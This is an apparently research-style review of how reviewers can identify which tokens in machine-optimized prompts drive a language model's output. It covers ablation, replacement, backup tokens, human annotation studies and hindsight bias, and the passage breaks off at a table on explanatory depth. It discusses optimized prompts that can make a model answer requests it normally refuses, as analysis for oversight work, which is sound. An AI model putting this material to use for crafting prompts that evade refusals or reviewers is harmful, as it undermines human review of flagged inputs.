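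A single token can contribute its own meaning to the output. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" moved one output from Arizona to Canada. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether this was typical by looking at replacements that had changed the output slightly. The new token was closer in meaning to the new word in the output than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. This tendency is modest, so a reviewer who expected every replacement to work like the Toronto example would often be wrong.

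Token order also matters. Shuffling all the tokens reduced the average BLEU score to 0.03. Keeping the last token in place and shuffling the others raised it only to 0.06, although the researchers had expected the earlier tokens to work in almost any order. Shuffling also separates the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, which may explain part of the drop.

How much of a prompt can be pruned varies considerably between models. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the pruning on five other models. They could shorten 86% of the optimized prompts on Pythia-12B and 60% on three smaller or similar-sized models. On OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six trained to follow instructions, they could shorten 27%, and the average prompt lost less than half a token. The chatbots that reviewers deal with are also trained this way, so it may be wrong to assume that a fifth of a flagged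 prompt is padding.

### The same edits on ordinary text

Optimized prompts are less peculiar than they look. When Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the Wikipedia passages that had supplied their target outputs, they could shorten more than 99.5% of them. On average, they could delete 23.8 of a passage's 39 tokens (61%) without changing the output. In 95% of the passages, the deleted tokens included at least one of the last ten, so the deletions weren't confined to distant context at the start.

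Replacement also gave similar results. In ordinary passages, key tokens can be replaced by a few related tokens and fillers by many unrelated ones. The last token is even harder to remove than the last token of an optimized prompt. Shuffling was as damaging to ordinary passages as to optimized prompts. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts work through the same processing that models apply to normal language.

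An ablation showing that half of a suspicious prompt is dispensable gives a reviewer no evidence that a program wrote it, since the same is true of an encyclopedia article. If anything, it suggests that a program didn't write the prompt, because less of the optimized prompts could be removed.

### Why another test found almost no padding

Melamed and colleagues had come to a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2023. From reading optimized prompts, they had guessed that a few recognizable tokens account for the prompts' whole effect. To test this, they took 100 optimized prompts and the plain prompts that these imitated, replaced each of the first six tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown text, and measured how much the distribution of the model's answers changed. The change was generally larger for the optimized prompts. With the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, very few tokens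 in the optimized prompts could be replaced without any effect.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of replacement. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that they tried a wide range of tokens, whereas the 2023 test used only the placeholder. They found an average of 302.8 equivalents among 10,000 candidates, so a candidate picked at random would leave the output unchanged only about 3% of the time. Testing each token with a single random replacement would therefore make nearly all of them look essential, even though three-quarters have a workable substitute. The placeholder might change the output more or less often than a random word would.

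The two teams also counted different things as a change. Suppose that replacing a token lowers the probability of the most probable next word from 0.6 to 0.5, and no other word overtakes it. A model that always picks the most probable word will write the same text, so Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues would count the replacement as harmless. But the distance between the two probability distributions is above zero, so Melamed and colleagues would record an effect. Both measures are legitimate, but the one based on distributions is better for a reviewer who is worried about rare harmful answers, because a prompt can make such an answer more likely without making it the most likely.

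Both experiments found the tokens in natural prompts more dispensable than those in optimized prompts. Pruning removed 61% of the tokens from natural passages and about 20% from optimized prompts, so the optimized prompts depended on more of what they contained, although the natural passages were also about four times as long and had more tokens to lose. The teams disagree only about whether optimized prompts contain any padding at all. The pruning results show that they do, at least when the test is whether the model's most probable output stays the same.

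The 2023 shuffling results depended on the model. With Pythia models, nearly all natural prompts were more sensitive to word order than their optimized counterparts, but with Mistral-7B only about a quarter were.

These experiments suggest that an unchanged output after a deletion is easier to interpret than a changed output after a replacement. If deleting a token leaves the output the same, the prompt as it stands can do without that token. If replacing a token changes the output, the cause may be the loss of the old token or the arrival of the new one. Switching between "Anne decides" and "Im decides", for example, removes one token and adds another. Trying several unrelated replacements helps to separate these causes, although a few dozen will not find every filler. With 30 random replacements, the chance of hitting at least one equivalent is about 96% for a token that has 1,000 of them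 among 10,000 candidates, but only about 4% for a token with the median of 15.

### The influence of nouns and punctuation

Melamed and colleagues switched from replacement to deletion in 2025. They deleted each token in turn from thousands of optimized prompts, made for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and for their small story model, and measured how much the output distribution changed. One token in each prompt usually had far more influence than the others, and most of the rest had very little. This result is closer to the guess that the 2023 replacement test contradicted. That test also covered only the first six positions, so in longer prompts it never replaced the last token, which is often the most influential.

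The influential tokens were mostly nouns and punctuation marks. The most influential token was most often a punctuation mark in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and a noun in instruction-tuned models. At lower ranks, nouns were the most common type in all the models. Natural prompts showed much the same pattern.

Punctuation probably matters so much because it tends to come at the end of the input. A base model starts a new sentence after a full stop but may continue the old one without it, which changes everything it writes afterwards. A chatbot's software usually adds its own markers after the user's text, so the user's last token is no longer the last one the model reads. That could be why punctuation is less dominant in instruction-tuned models, although Melamed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

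As with the exclamation mark in the story model's prompt, the most influential token may reveal little about the subject of the output. Another of the 2025 prompts, made for Pythia-1.4B, stands in for a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation site. Its most influential token is the punctuation at the end, "?).", with a score of 3.68. "URL", which relates to the subject, comes second with 2.65.

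### When the part that is enough makes no sense

Work on older models gives little reason to expect that pruning an unreadable prompt will make it readable. In 2018, Feng and colleagues took readable questions and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a method they called input reduction. One question, about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered "Colorado Springs experiments". When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

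They then tested whether people could also answer the reduced questions. They sampled 200 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs, choosing only ones the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers looked for the answers in the paragraphs using the original questions, and another group used the reduced versions. People's F1 score was 80.58 on the original questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the right one. The model's answers were the same for both versions, because the procedure kept only deletions that left them unchanged.

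Input reduction also lowered human accuracy on other tasks. On questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 76.40% to 27.66% for pairs where the second sentence did follow, but hardly changed for unrelated pairs, which people had found difficult even before the reduction. Feng and colleagues also showed workers the original question with two shortened versions, one produced by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and asked which they preferred. For SQuAD, people chose the version from input reduction 53.70% of the time, so the words that were enough for the model looked almost random to readers.

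In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found an even larger gap with images. They looked for sufficient pixel subsets, small sets of pixels that make a classifier give its original label with high confidence when all the others are replaced with a neutral value. They hid pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least. On a standard collection of tiny photographs with ten possible labels, the classifiers were about as accurate with 5% of the pixels, roughly 50 per picture, as with whole images.

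Four people tried to label 100 of these reduced images and got 19.2% right. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on the full pictures. Carter and colleagues think the four beat chance because of color, since a few blue pixels suggest a ship, a bird or an airplane. Four is a very small sample, but a larger group would hardly have closed so wide a gap with the full pictures.

One explanation for how a classifier can be right about meaningless-looking input is overconfidence, which Feng and colleagues blamed. Nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsensical questions, so they kept their original answers as words were deleted. Training the SQuAD model to be uncertain about reduced questions helped somewhat. Afterwards, the shortest questions that preserved its answers averaged five words instead of just over two, and people's scores on the reduced questions rose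 to 51.61. One question that had been reduced to "did" now stopped at "spend Astor money on?". The model's accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same.

Carter and colleagues argued that the remnants contain real information. They trained new classifiers on only the remaining 5% of pixels, and these were almost as accurate on reduced test images as ordinary classifiers are on whole ones. Part of that success may come from choosing the pixels based on the first classifier's label, since the positions of the surviving pixels may have revealed something about the label even if their colors did not. But their argument is plausible for some of the larger photographs they studied, where a human can see what the surviving pixels show. In one picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels traced the edge of the plate and the table around it.

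### Later evidence from language models

The models in these experiments are old and small, and each could do only one task. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested whether better training would prevent unreadable remnants. They found such remnants regardless of the model's architecture, the random starting point of its training or the subject matter, even in models first trained on large amounts of general text, as all modern language models are. They also found that penalizing overconfidence on the remnants did not make models more robust or better on new data. So the repair that Feng and colleagues tried may make remnants easier to read without improving the model in other ways.

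For large language models, the closest counterpart is a study by Alfageeh and colleagues, who used delta debugging to shorten a 1,749-character worked example of turning a programming request into a logical formula. They tested six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and each had to keep producing the same formulas for two new requests. On average, they could delete 65.3% of the example's characters. With Llama-3.3-70B they could delete 87.3%, leaving about 29 tokens. The deletions tended to remove plain-English explanations and keep labels such as "P1" and "C4". Larger models generally needed less of the example, but model family was a better predictor than size.

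*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that models sometimes did better on a task after researchers pruned the examples in a natural prompt, and that the pruned prompts could perform about as well as the gibberish found by a search algorithm. Deletion alone can also produce text that looks rather like an optimized prompt. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues describe many of their pruned Wikipedia passages as unstructured lists of tokens or, at best, telegraphic text.

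The finding that a small part of a prompt can be enough has held up in models thousands of times larger than those of 2018. But none of these newer studies asked people to read the remnants, and apparently no other study has followed up on the human half of the experiment. A programmer might find the remnants of the logic example fairly readable, since the labels and formulas survived.

Remnants also differ in how well they carry over to other models. The pixel subsets mostly failed to carry over. One classifier labeled 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but a second network with the same design and training data labeled only 25.8% of them correctly. Text carries over better. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced sentences to a different model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. In the experiment by Alfageeh and colleagues, a remnant made with one model got a usable answer from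 another in 22 of 30 pairings, and the shortest remnants tended to carry over worst. A reviewer who cannot run the model that received a flagged prompt could therefore learn something by testing a similar one, but should not trust a heavily pruned version of the prompt.

### Tokens that cover for each other

Deleting one token at a time can fail completely when a prompt has a backup. Suppose that two tokens, A and B, each do the same job. With both present, the probability of the output is 0.9. With either one alone it is still 0.9, and with neither it is 0.1. Leave-one-out then gives

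importance of A = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

importance of B = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

and a reviewer would conclude that neither token matters. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so together they account for most of the output. Only a test that removes the pair can show this.

Backups of this kind are likely in practice. A prompt that mentions both "creditors" and "debts" may lead to the same story if a reviewer deletes only one of them. Someone who wants a prompt to keep working after edits could also repeat the important part on purpose.

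Greedy pruning doesn't solve the problem either. It deletes A or B at random, and the output doesn't change. The remaining token then looks essential and the deleted one looks like padding, even though either could have been deleted. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues describe prunable tokens as ones the model ignores. Some surely are, but their test can't distinguish an ignored token from one whose effect another token duplicates.

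Feng and colleagues found that a word's importance score can depend heavily on which other words are present. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step of the reduction. After they deleted the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important. In another case, the question was where the Broncos had practiced for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave different locations for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word in the question. Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still answered correctly, with slightly more confidence. A reviewer could have learned very little from an initial ranking about which words the model needed.

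Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A ten-token prompt has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible sets of tokens to delete, and a 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs. Shapley scores average a token's effect over many combinations, which gives A and B equal credit but takes many more runs.

A tester who has already pruned a prompt can check for backup tokens in fewer runs by returning to the full prompt and deleting only the tokens that pruning kept, one at a time. If a token is essential in the short prompt but dispensable in the full one, one or more of the pruned tokens must have been serving as its backup. In the example, pruning might delete A and leave B. Deleting B from the full prompt then changes nothing, which shows that B has a backup. To identify A as that backup, the tester removes B from the short prompt and restores the pruned tokens one by one. When the backup consists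 of several tokens working together, the tester has to restore them in groups. For a ten-token prompt, this check usually adds fewer than 20 runs.

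## Marking the driving tokens by eye

Ablation requires rerunning the model, and a thorough replacement test takes thousands of runs. A reviewer who could mark the driving tokens just by looking at a flagged prompt and its output would not need to run the model. Only one published study seems to have tested whether people can do this with optimized prompts, and the four people who did the marking were its authors.

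### The annotation study

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues labeled tokens from the 208 prompts they had optimized for Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the annotator saw the full prompt and the text Pythia had produced from it, and decided whether the token was intuitively important for producing that text. The tokens appeared in random order. In total, 1,971 tokens, about 95% of them, received a label from at least one annotator.

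The paper prints eight of these labels as examples, and most are easy to follow. Pythia continued "1953 that Dix Teachers 1989 Archbishopreceived a Hamilton Legacy" with "Award for his contributions to education", and the annotator marked "that" as unimportant. It continued another prompt with "from the Greek Orthodox Church", and the annotator marked "Greece" as important.

A third label, which marks "leaving" as important, is more surprising. The prompt ends in "forests constitute reliable leaving habitats", and the output is "for many species of birds and mammals." "Forests" and "habitats" have a much clearer connection to that output. The paper doesn't list the equivalents of these eight tokens beside the labels, so readers can't check whether the annotator was right.

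To test the labels as a whole, the researchers compared them with the size of each token's equivalent set, which is how many of 10,000 common tokens can replace the token without changing the output. Tokens that the annotators marked as important had far fewer equivalents. The difference holds for both language-like tokens (words and word fragments) and non-linguistic tokens (digits, punctuation and bits of code).

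| Tokens | Median equivalents, marked important | Median equivalents, marked unimportant | Mean equivalents, marked important | Mean equivalents, marked unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 35 | 163.4 | 372.2 |
| Language-like | 2 | 23 | 150.8 | 298.7 |
| Non-linguistic | 13.5 | 83 | 268.6 | 538.4 |

The body of the paper gives the median for unimportant tokens as 15, while the appendix gives 35. The appendix is probably right, because the median for all tokens is also 15 and should lie between the medians of the two groups, as it does if those are 2 and 35. Someone may have copied the overall median into the body by mistake, which would make the annotators look worse than they were.

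The paper doesn't report how many tokens the annotators marked as important, but the means allow an estimate. The mean for all tokens is 302.8, so if s is the share marked as important,

163.4 × s + 372.2 × (1 − s) = 302.8

which gives s = 0.33, or about a third. The same calculation for each type of token suggests that the annotators marked roughly 40% of the language-like tokens and 10% of the non-linguistic ones. They were clearly inclined to skip symbols, but since the difference in equivalents also appears within each type, they were doing more than separating words from symbols.

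### What the overlap means for a single token

A real difference between two groups may be of little help in judging a single token. Half of the tokens marked as important had at most two equivalents. The mean was 163.4, so the other half must have averaged more than 320. The annotators therefore thought some tokens were important even though hundreds of others would have worked as well.

The tokens they dismissed are a bigger problem for a reviewer. Half of these had 35 equivalents or fewer, so at least 9,965 of the 10,000 candidates changed the output. In its printed examples, the paper uses 50 equivalents as the line between tokens with few substitutes and tokens with many, and by that standard at least half of the dismissed tokens had few.

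The means correspond to about a 98% chance that randomly replacing a token marked as important changes the output, and a 96% chance for a token marked as unimportant. A reviewer who assumed that an "unimportant" token could be replaced without changing the output would nearly always be wrong.

This standard is strict, because even a rephrased output counts as a change. The labels might look more accurate if only a change of topic counted.

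A supervisor would probably want to know the hit rate, the share of driving tokens that the annotators marked. The paper doesn't give one, but the published figures put an upper limit on it. The annotators dismissed about two-thirds of the tokens, and half of those, or about a third of all tokens, had 35 equivalents or fewer. They marked only the remaining third as important. Even if every marked token also had 35 equivalents or fewer, they would have found at most half of the tokens in that range. The cut-off of 35 is arbitrary, and they may have done better on the quarter of tokens that have no equivalents.

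The comparison also leaves out the labels for about a fifth of the tokens. The annotators saw full prompts, but the researchers counted equivalents only after pruning, so the pruned tokens have no equivalent set. Labeling one of these tokens important would be an especially clear mistake, and labeling it unimportant would be a clear success, but the paper doesn't report how often annotators did either.

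### How much the annotators agreed

All four annotators labeled a subset of 50 tokens. They were unanimous on 63.3% of these, and at least three of them agreed on 89.8%. (These percentages match 31 and 44 tokens out of 49, so one token seems to have dropped out.)

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. With four people and two labels, at least three will agree unless the vote splits evenly. If each annotator marks a token as important with probability p, independently of the others, then

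P(all four agree) = p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

P(at least three agree) = 1 − 6p²(1 − p)²

Flipping a coin corresponds to p = 1/2. The annotators' rate was closer to 1/3, which makes agreement by chance more likely because people who mostly say "unimportant" will often give the same answer.

| | All four agree | At least three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Independent marking of a third of the tokens | 21.0% | 70.4% |
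| The four annotators | 63.3% | 89.8% |

The annotators agreed well beyond either chance level. A shared habit of skipping symbols explains little of this agreement. If each annotator had independently marked 40% of language-like tokens and 10% of non-linguistic ones, they would have been unanimous on only about 27% of tokens.

A chance-corrected score makes it easier to compare their agreement with that in other studies. If the subset had 49 tokens, the votes were unanimous on 31, three to one on 13 and evenly split on 5. Two annotators picked at random would then agree on about 80% of the tokens, compared with 56% by chance if each marks a third. The score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

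(0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. People usually call a score around 0.55 moderate. With so few tokens, the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

Even high agreement would not prove that the labels were right. The annotators were colleagues on the same project and could have shared a mistaken idea of what drives the output.

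### Would a simple rule do as well?

In the abstract, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues state that human experts can "reliably identify the most influential tokens" once they have seen the output. The version published at a workshop in November 2025 has the same wording. The results support the weaker claim that these four experts picked out a group of tokens with fewer equivalents than the rest.

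The annotators had an unusual advantage because they had made the prompts and were studying how the prompts worked. They also knew the output, which can make a token look like an obvious clue. The paper doesn't say whether they labeled the tokens before or after seeing the ablation results.

The study also does not compare the reviewers with a simple rule, such as "mark the last token and every content word" (nouns, names, verbs and adjectives). A program could apply this rule instantly, so human reviewers are only worth using if they do better.

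The last token alone could account for much of the result, because it has almost no equivalents, meaning replacements that keep the output the same. A pruned prompt has about eight tokens, and the annotators marked between two and three of them. If they always marked the last one, last tokens made up about 37% of their marks. The median would then fall to 2 if about one in five of their other marks were on tokens with two equivalents or fewer. Choosing those other tokens at random might come close to that, since at least one in eight has no equivalents and more have one or two. It is unknown whether the annotators always marked the last token, but someone who knew only that last tokens matter could have produced a similar median.

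The rule also reproduces seven of the eight printed labels. The exception is "dominance", a noun that the annotator dismissed in a prompt about Jacksonville. Eight labels are far too few to support a conclusion, but they give no evidence that the annotators used knowledge beyond what is in the rule.

The 2025 experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest where the rule would work and where it would fail. They print four optimized prompts, each with the three tokens whose deletion changed the output distribution most. In all four, deleting the last token had the largest effect. The content words are harder to sort. One prompt for the small story model begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. It stands in for a sentence about Tom, who was nice and played in the grass. Deleting the full stop scores 16.23, deleting "Bee" scores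 2.75 and deleting "dancers" scores 0.74. No other word, including "Tom", scores above 0.74.

The rule would mark more than a dozen words in this prompt, but only one of them has much effect. A person might do better by marking fewer words, but this example would probably mislead them. Anyone who knew that the prompt replaced a sentence about Tom would mark "Tom" and have no particular reason to mark "Bee".

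### Longer prompts and harmful outputs

The annotators' task was also easier than most review work because the texts were short. The prompts had ten tokens and the outputs averaged 8.4, giving an average of 84 possible pairings of a prompt token with an output token. An annotator can check these for a connection in a few seconds. A 100-token prompt with a 500-token answer has 50,000 pairings, and some of them will look meaningful by chance.

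The outputs were harmless sentence endings about subjects such as birds, churches and railroads, so a driving token could have a visible counterpart in the output. A reviewer of flagged prompts may instead need to know why a model agreed to a request it normally refuses. The words of a harmful answer would mostly reflect the request, and the tokens that prevented the refusal might have no counterpart in the answer. Nobody has tested whether people can find such tokens by eye.

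As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the annotation study on optimized prompts with other annotators or models. Nando Tezoh and colleagues cite it and compare methods for producing readable prompts, but they score readability with a language model. Those scores can't show whether a person can find the tokens that matter.

### Judging which step of a model's reasoning mattered

The closest comparison comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before giving an answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in this text influenced a later one. They used solutions to grade-school math problems by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. To find the influential sentences, they applied leave-one-out to sentences instead of tokens:

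1. Choose a target sentence and delete one of the sentences before it.
2. Have the model write the target again, using greedy decoding.
3. Ask another language model how similar the new sentence is to the original. If they differ substantially, the deleted sentence was influential.

Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and listed four earlier sentences, only one of which was influential. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence.

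Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48% right and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Average accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

Participants often agreed even when they were wrong. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). This is a good reason not to treat the agreement among the four annotators as evidence of accuracy.

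In one question, the model calculates the price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. It gets $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" Participants most often chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price as the influential one. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

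Those participants may have been right that the calculation mattered and wrong only about what would happen if it alone were deleted. The next sentence in the reasoning repeats the discounted price, so the model could still use that price after the calculation was gone. This is the backup problem again. The 29% therefore probably understates how well people follow the reasoning, though it does measure how well they predict the effect of a single deletion.

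The two studies are hard to compare directly because the participants had to choose between fluent sentences that all seemed relevant, while the annotators could quickly dismiss stray symbols and fragments. But Levy and colleagues checked every answer against an ablation and reported how many were right. Without the same check, the annotation study's result is much harder to interpret.

People may struggle with this task because the text doesn't contain the information they need. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step as

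importance = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

They estimated each probability by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from that point. In one geometry solution, two sentences both look like routine self-checking. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer doesn't change. In the second, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

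Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best judge without special training beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained judges reached roughly half of that maximum on wrong solutions, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones. Part of their success on wrong solutions may come from the shortcut of picking the step that states the final answer, which is often important. Marking the last token of a prompt would be a similar shortcut.

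These judges were models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a person might notice more. But even after training on thousands of measured steps, they couldn't reliably judge importance from the text, so telling human reviewers to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people which step of a solution led most directly to the answer. The solutions came from GPT-5 in six formats and averaged about four steps. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, lower than the 0.55 estimated for the four annotators. The study measured only whether people agreed, not whether they had found the step that influenced the model.

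The same participants were much better at finding mistakes. When Lim and colleagues planted an error in a step-by-step solution, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in the plain format and about 52% of the time in the least helpful one. Readers can check a calculation against the problem, but they would have to run the model again to check a step's influence on it.

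## How knowing the output distorts an explanation, and how to test for it

A reviewer who knows what a model wrote will usually look for the words in the prompt that led to it. This is sensible because the output is evidence about what mattered, but knowing it also makes some words look more important, and the reviewer may not notice this. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The four annotators who marked tokens for Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues could always see the output, so it is unclear how much of their success came from reading the prompt and how much from working backward from the output.

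### What an outcome does to the facts before it

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know about. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta, and the cases of two people in therapy. Each event had four possible outcomes.

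Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the description. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. These are the averages for one version of the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group:

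| Outcome | Estimate by students who knew no outcome | Estimate by students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with different events and classes, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, whether it was true or false. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

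In a part of the experiment closer to marking tokens, the students rated how important each fact in the description had been in determining the outcome, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among students who thought the British had won, 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. The statement that the campaign began in November 1814 and "was not glorious" scored 5.89 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.61 among those who thought the British had.

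We can treat the description's twelve facts like the tokens of a short prompt and count each group's three highest-rated facts as its marks. Students who knew no outcome would have marked the small size of the Gurkha army, the governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkhas once and for all, and the one commander who escaped defeat. Students who thought the British had won would have marked the officers' caution, the difficulty of finding the enemy, and the extremes of heat and cold. The two sets don't overlap. Each group had only about 16 students, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but the ratings depended significantly on the reported outcome in all six versions.

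The average importance students gave the facts hardly changed from one outcome to another, but they rated some facts higher and others lower. In the two versions where students were asked what they had relied on, those who knew an outcome said they had relied less on the description and more on outside knowledge. A reviewer could easily rely more on outside knowledge too when a garbled prompt doesn't contain enough to explain the output.

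Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. Their probability estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really didn't know. The outcome they were trying to ignore also affected their ratings of the facts. Of 184 average ratings, 128 moved in the same direction as in the first experiment. Another 94 students guessed how people who hadn't been given an outcome had answered, and those who knew an outcome overestimated its probability by 8.7 points. They also gave more reasons for their answers than students who knew no outcome, so a long list of reasons doesn't show that a reviewer could have found them without knowing the output.

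Fischhoff favored the explanation that people combine an outcome with everything else they know about an event, so automatically that they may not realize it. He also considered that people might reason backward from the outcome. This could hide the other ways events might have gone, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit may never see the wrong turns near the entrance.

Some of the change may be justified. If several similar wars had ended in Gurkha victories, it would be reasonable to give more weight to the facts that favored the Gurkhas. Fischhoff suspected that most of the shift was unjustified, but he admitted that it was hard to tell, because there is no clear way to assign correct weights to the causes of a unique event. This is easier to check with prompts, because ablation can show whether the reviewer was right to change their mind.

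### How large the bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

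If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it would. The figure would be 50% with no bias, and it was just over 70% in Fischhoff's first experiment. Both meta-analyses found that general-knowledge questions can produce especially large effects, so the size of the effect depends on the type of task. None of the usual tasks is much like reading an optimized prompt.

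Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, gave 431 Brazilians the version that asks people to ignore the outcome. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. Both failures also tested an idea about depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of each other.

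The larger literature makes it very likely that the bias is real. But the failures are a good reason to measure, rather than assume, how strongly it affects reviewers of prompts.

### Blurred faces and reversed songs

A garbled prompt is more like a blurred picture than a passage of history. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004) showed people blurred celebrity faces that gradually became clear, and recorded when they recognized each one. Later, the participants either recalled how blurred a face had been when they recognized it or predicted how blurred it could be for someone else to still recognize it. They overestimated how well people could recognize a blurred face without already knowing whose it was. The error was larger for faces they had seen earlier in the experiment, and instructions to avoid it didn't help.

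The three researchers suggested that people find a known face easier to process and mistake this ease for clarity in the picture. Reviewers could make a similar mistake with prompts. Someone who knows that Pythia's output was about paying off debts will notice "creditors" in the prompt immediately, and may conclude that anyone would have.

*Shared visual attention reduces hindsight bias* used a simpler judgment.

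In this 2012 study, some participants judged whether blurred photos contained a person. Others saw the sharp versions and estimated how many of the first group had guessed that a person was there. Their estimates showed a bias very similar to the one in judgments of historical events. The bias was smaller when the two groups paid attention to the same parts of the photos, so it may arise partly because people who know the answer look straight at the relevant part.

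In these experiments, the pictures really did contain what people saw in them. When people look for meaning in noise, what they find is not always there. In May 1985, in an American television report called "The Devil Worshippers", a disk jockey told the reporter that many people hear "my sweet Satan" when part of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" is played backward. He then played it backward, and the reporter easily heard the phrase. Although this was one man with no comparison group, the procedure was clearly flawed. The reporter already knew what to listen for, so his hearing the phrase was very weak evidence that anyone had put it there.

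In *Subliminal Messages*, published the same year, Vokey and Read distinguished between the presence of such messages in recordings and their effect on listeners. They concentrated on the effect and, across a wide variety of tasks, found no evidence that the messages influenced behavior. Optimized prompts, unlike reversed songs, do have an effect, which anyone can confirm by running the model. It remains doubtful whether the words that stand out to an informed reader cause that effect.

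### The feeling of understanding a model

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people rated their knowledge of devices and natural phenomena lower after trying to explain them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people with little technical background who were trying to understand an AI model.

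The model estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail, such as the number of dependents, raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, then wrote an explanation of how the model worked. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict and saw how many they had got right. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

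| Stage | 40 supervised participants | 107 online workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without shading | Not tested | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded spreadsheet | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

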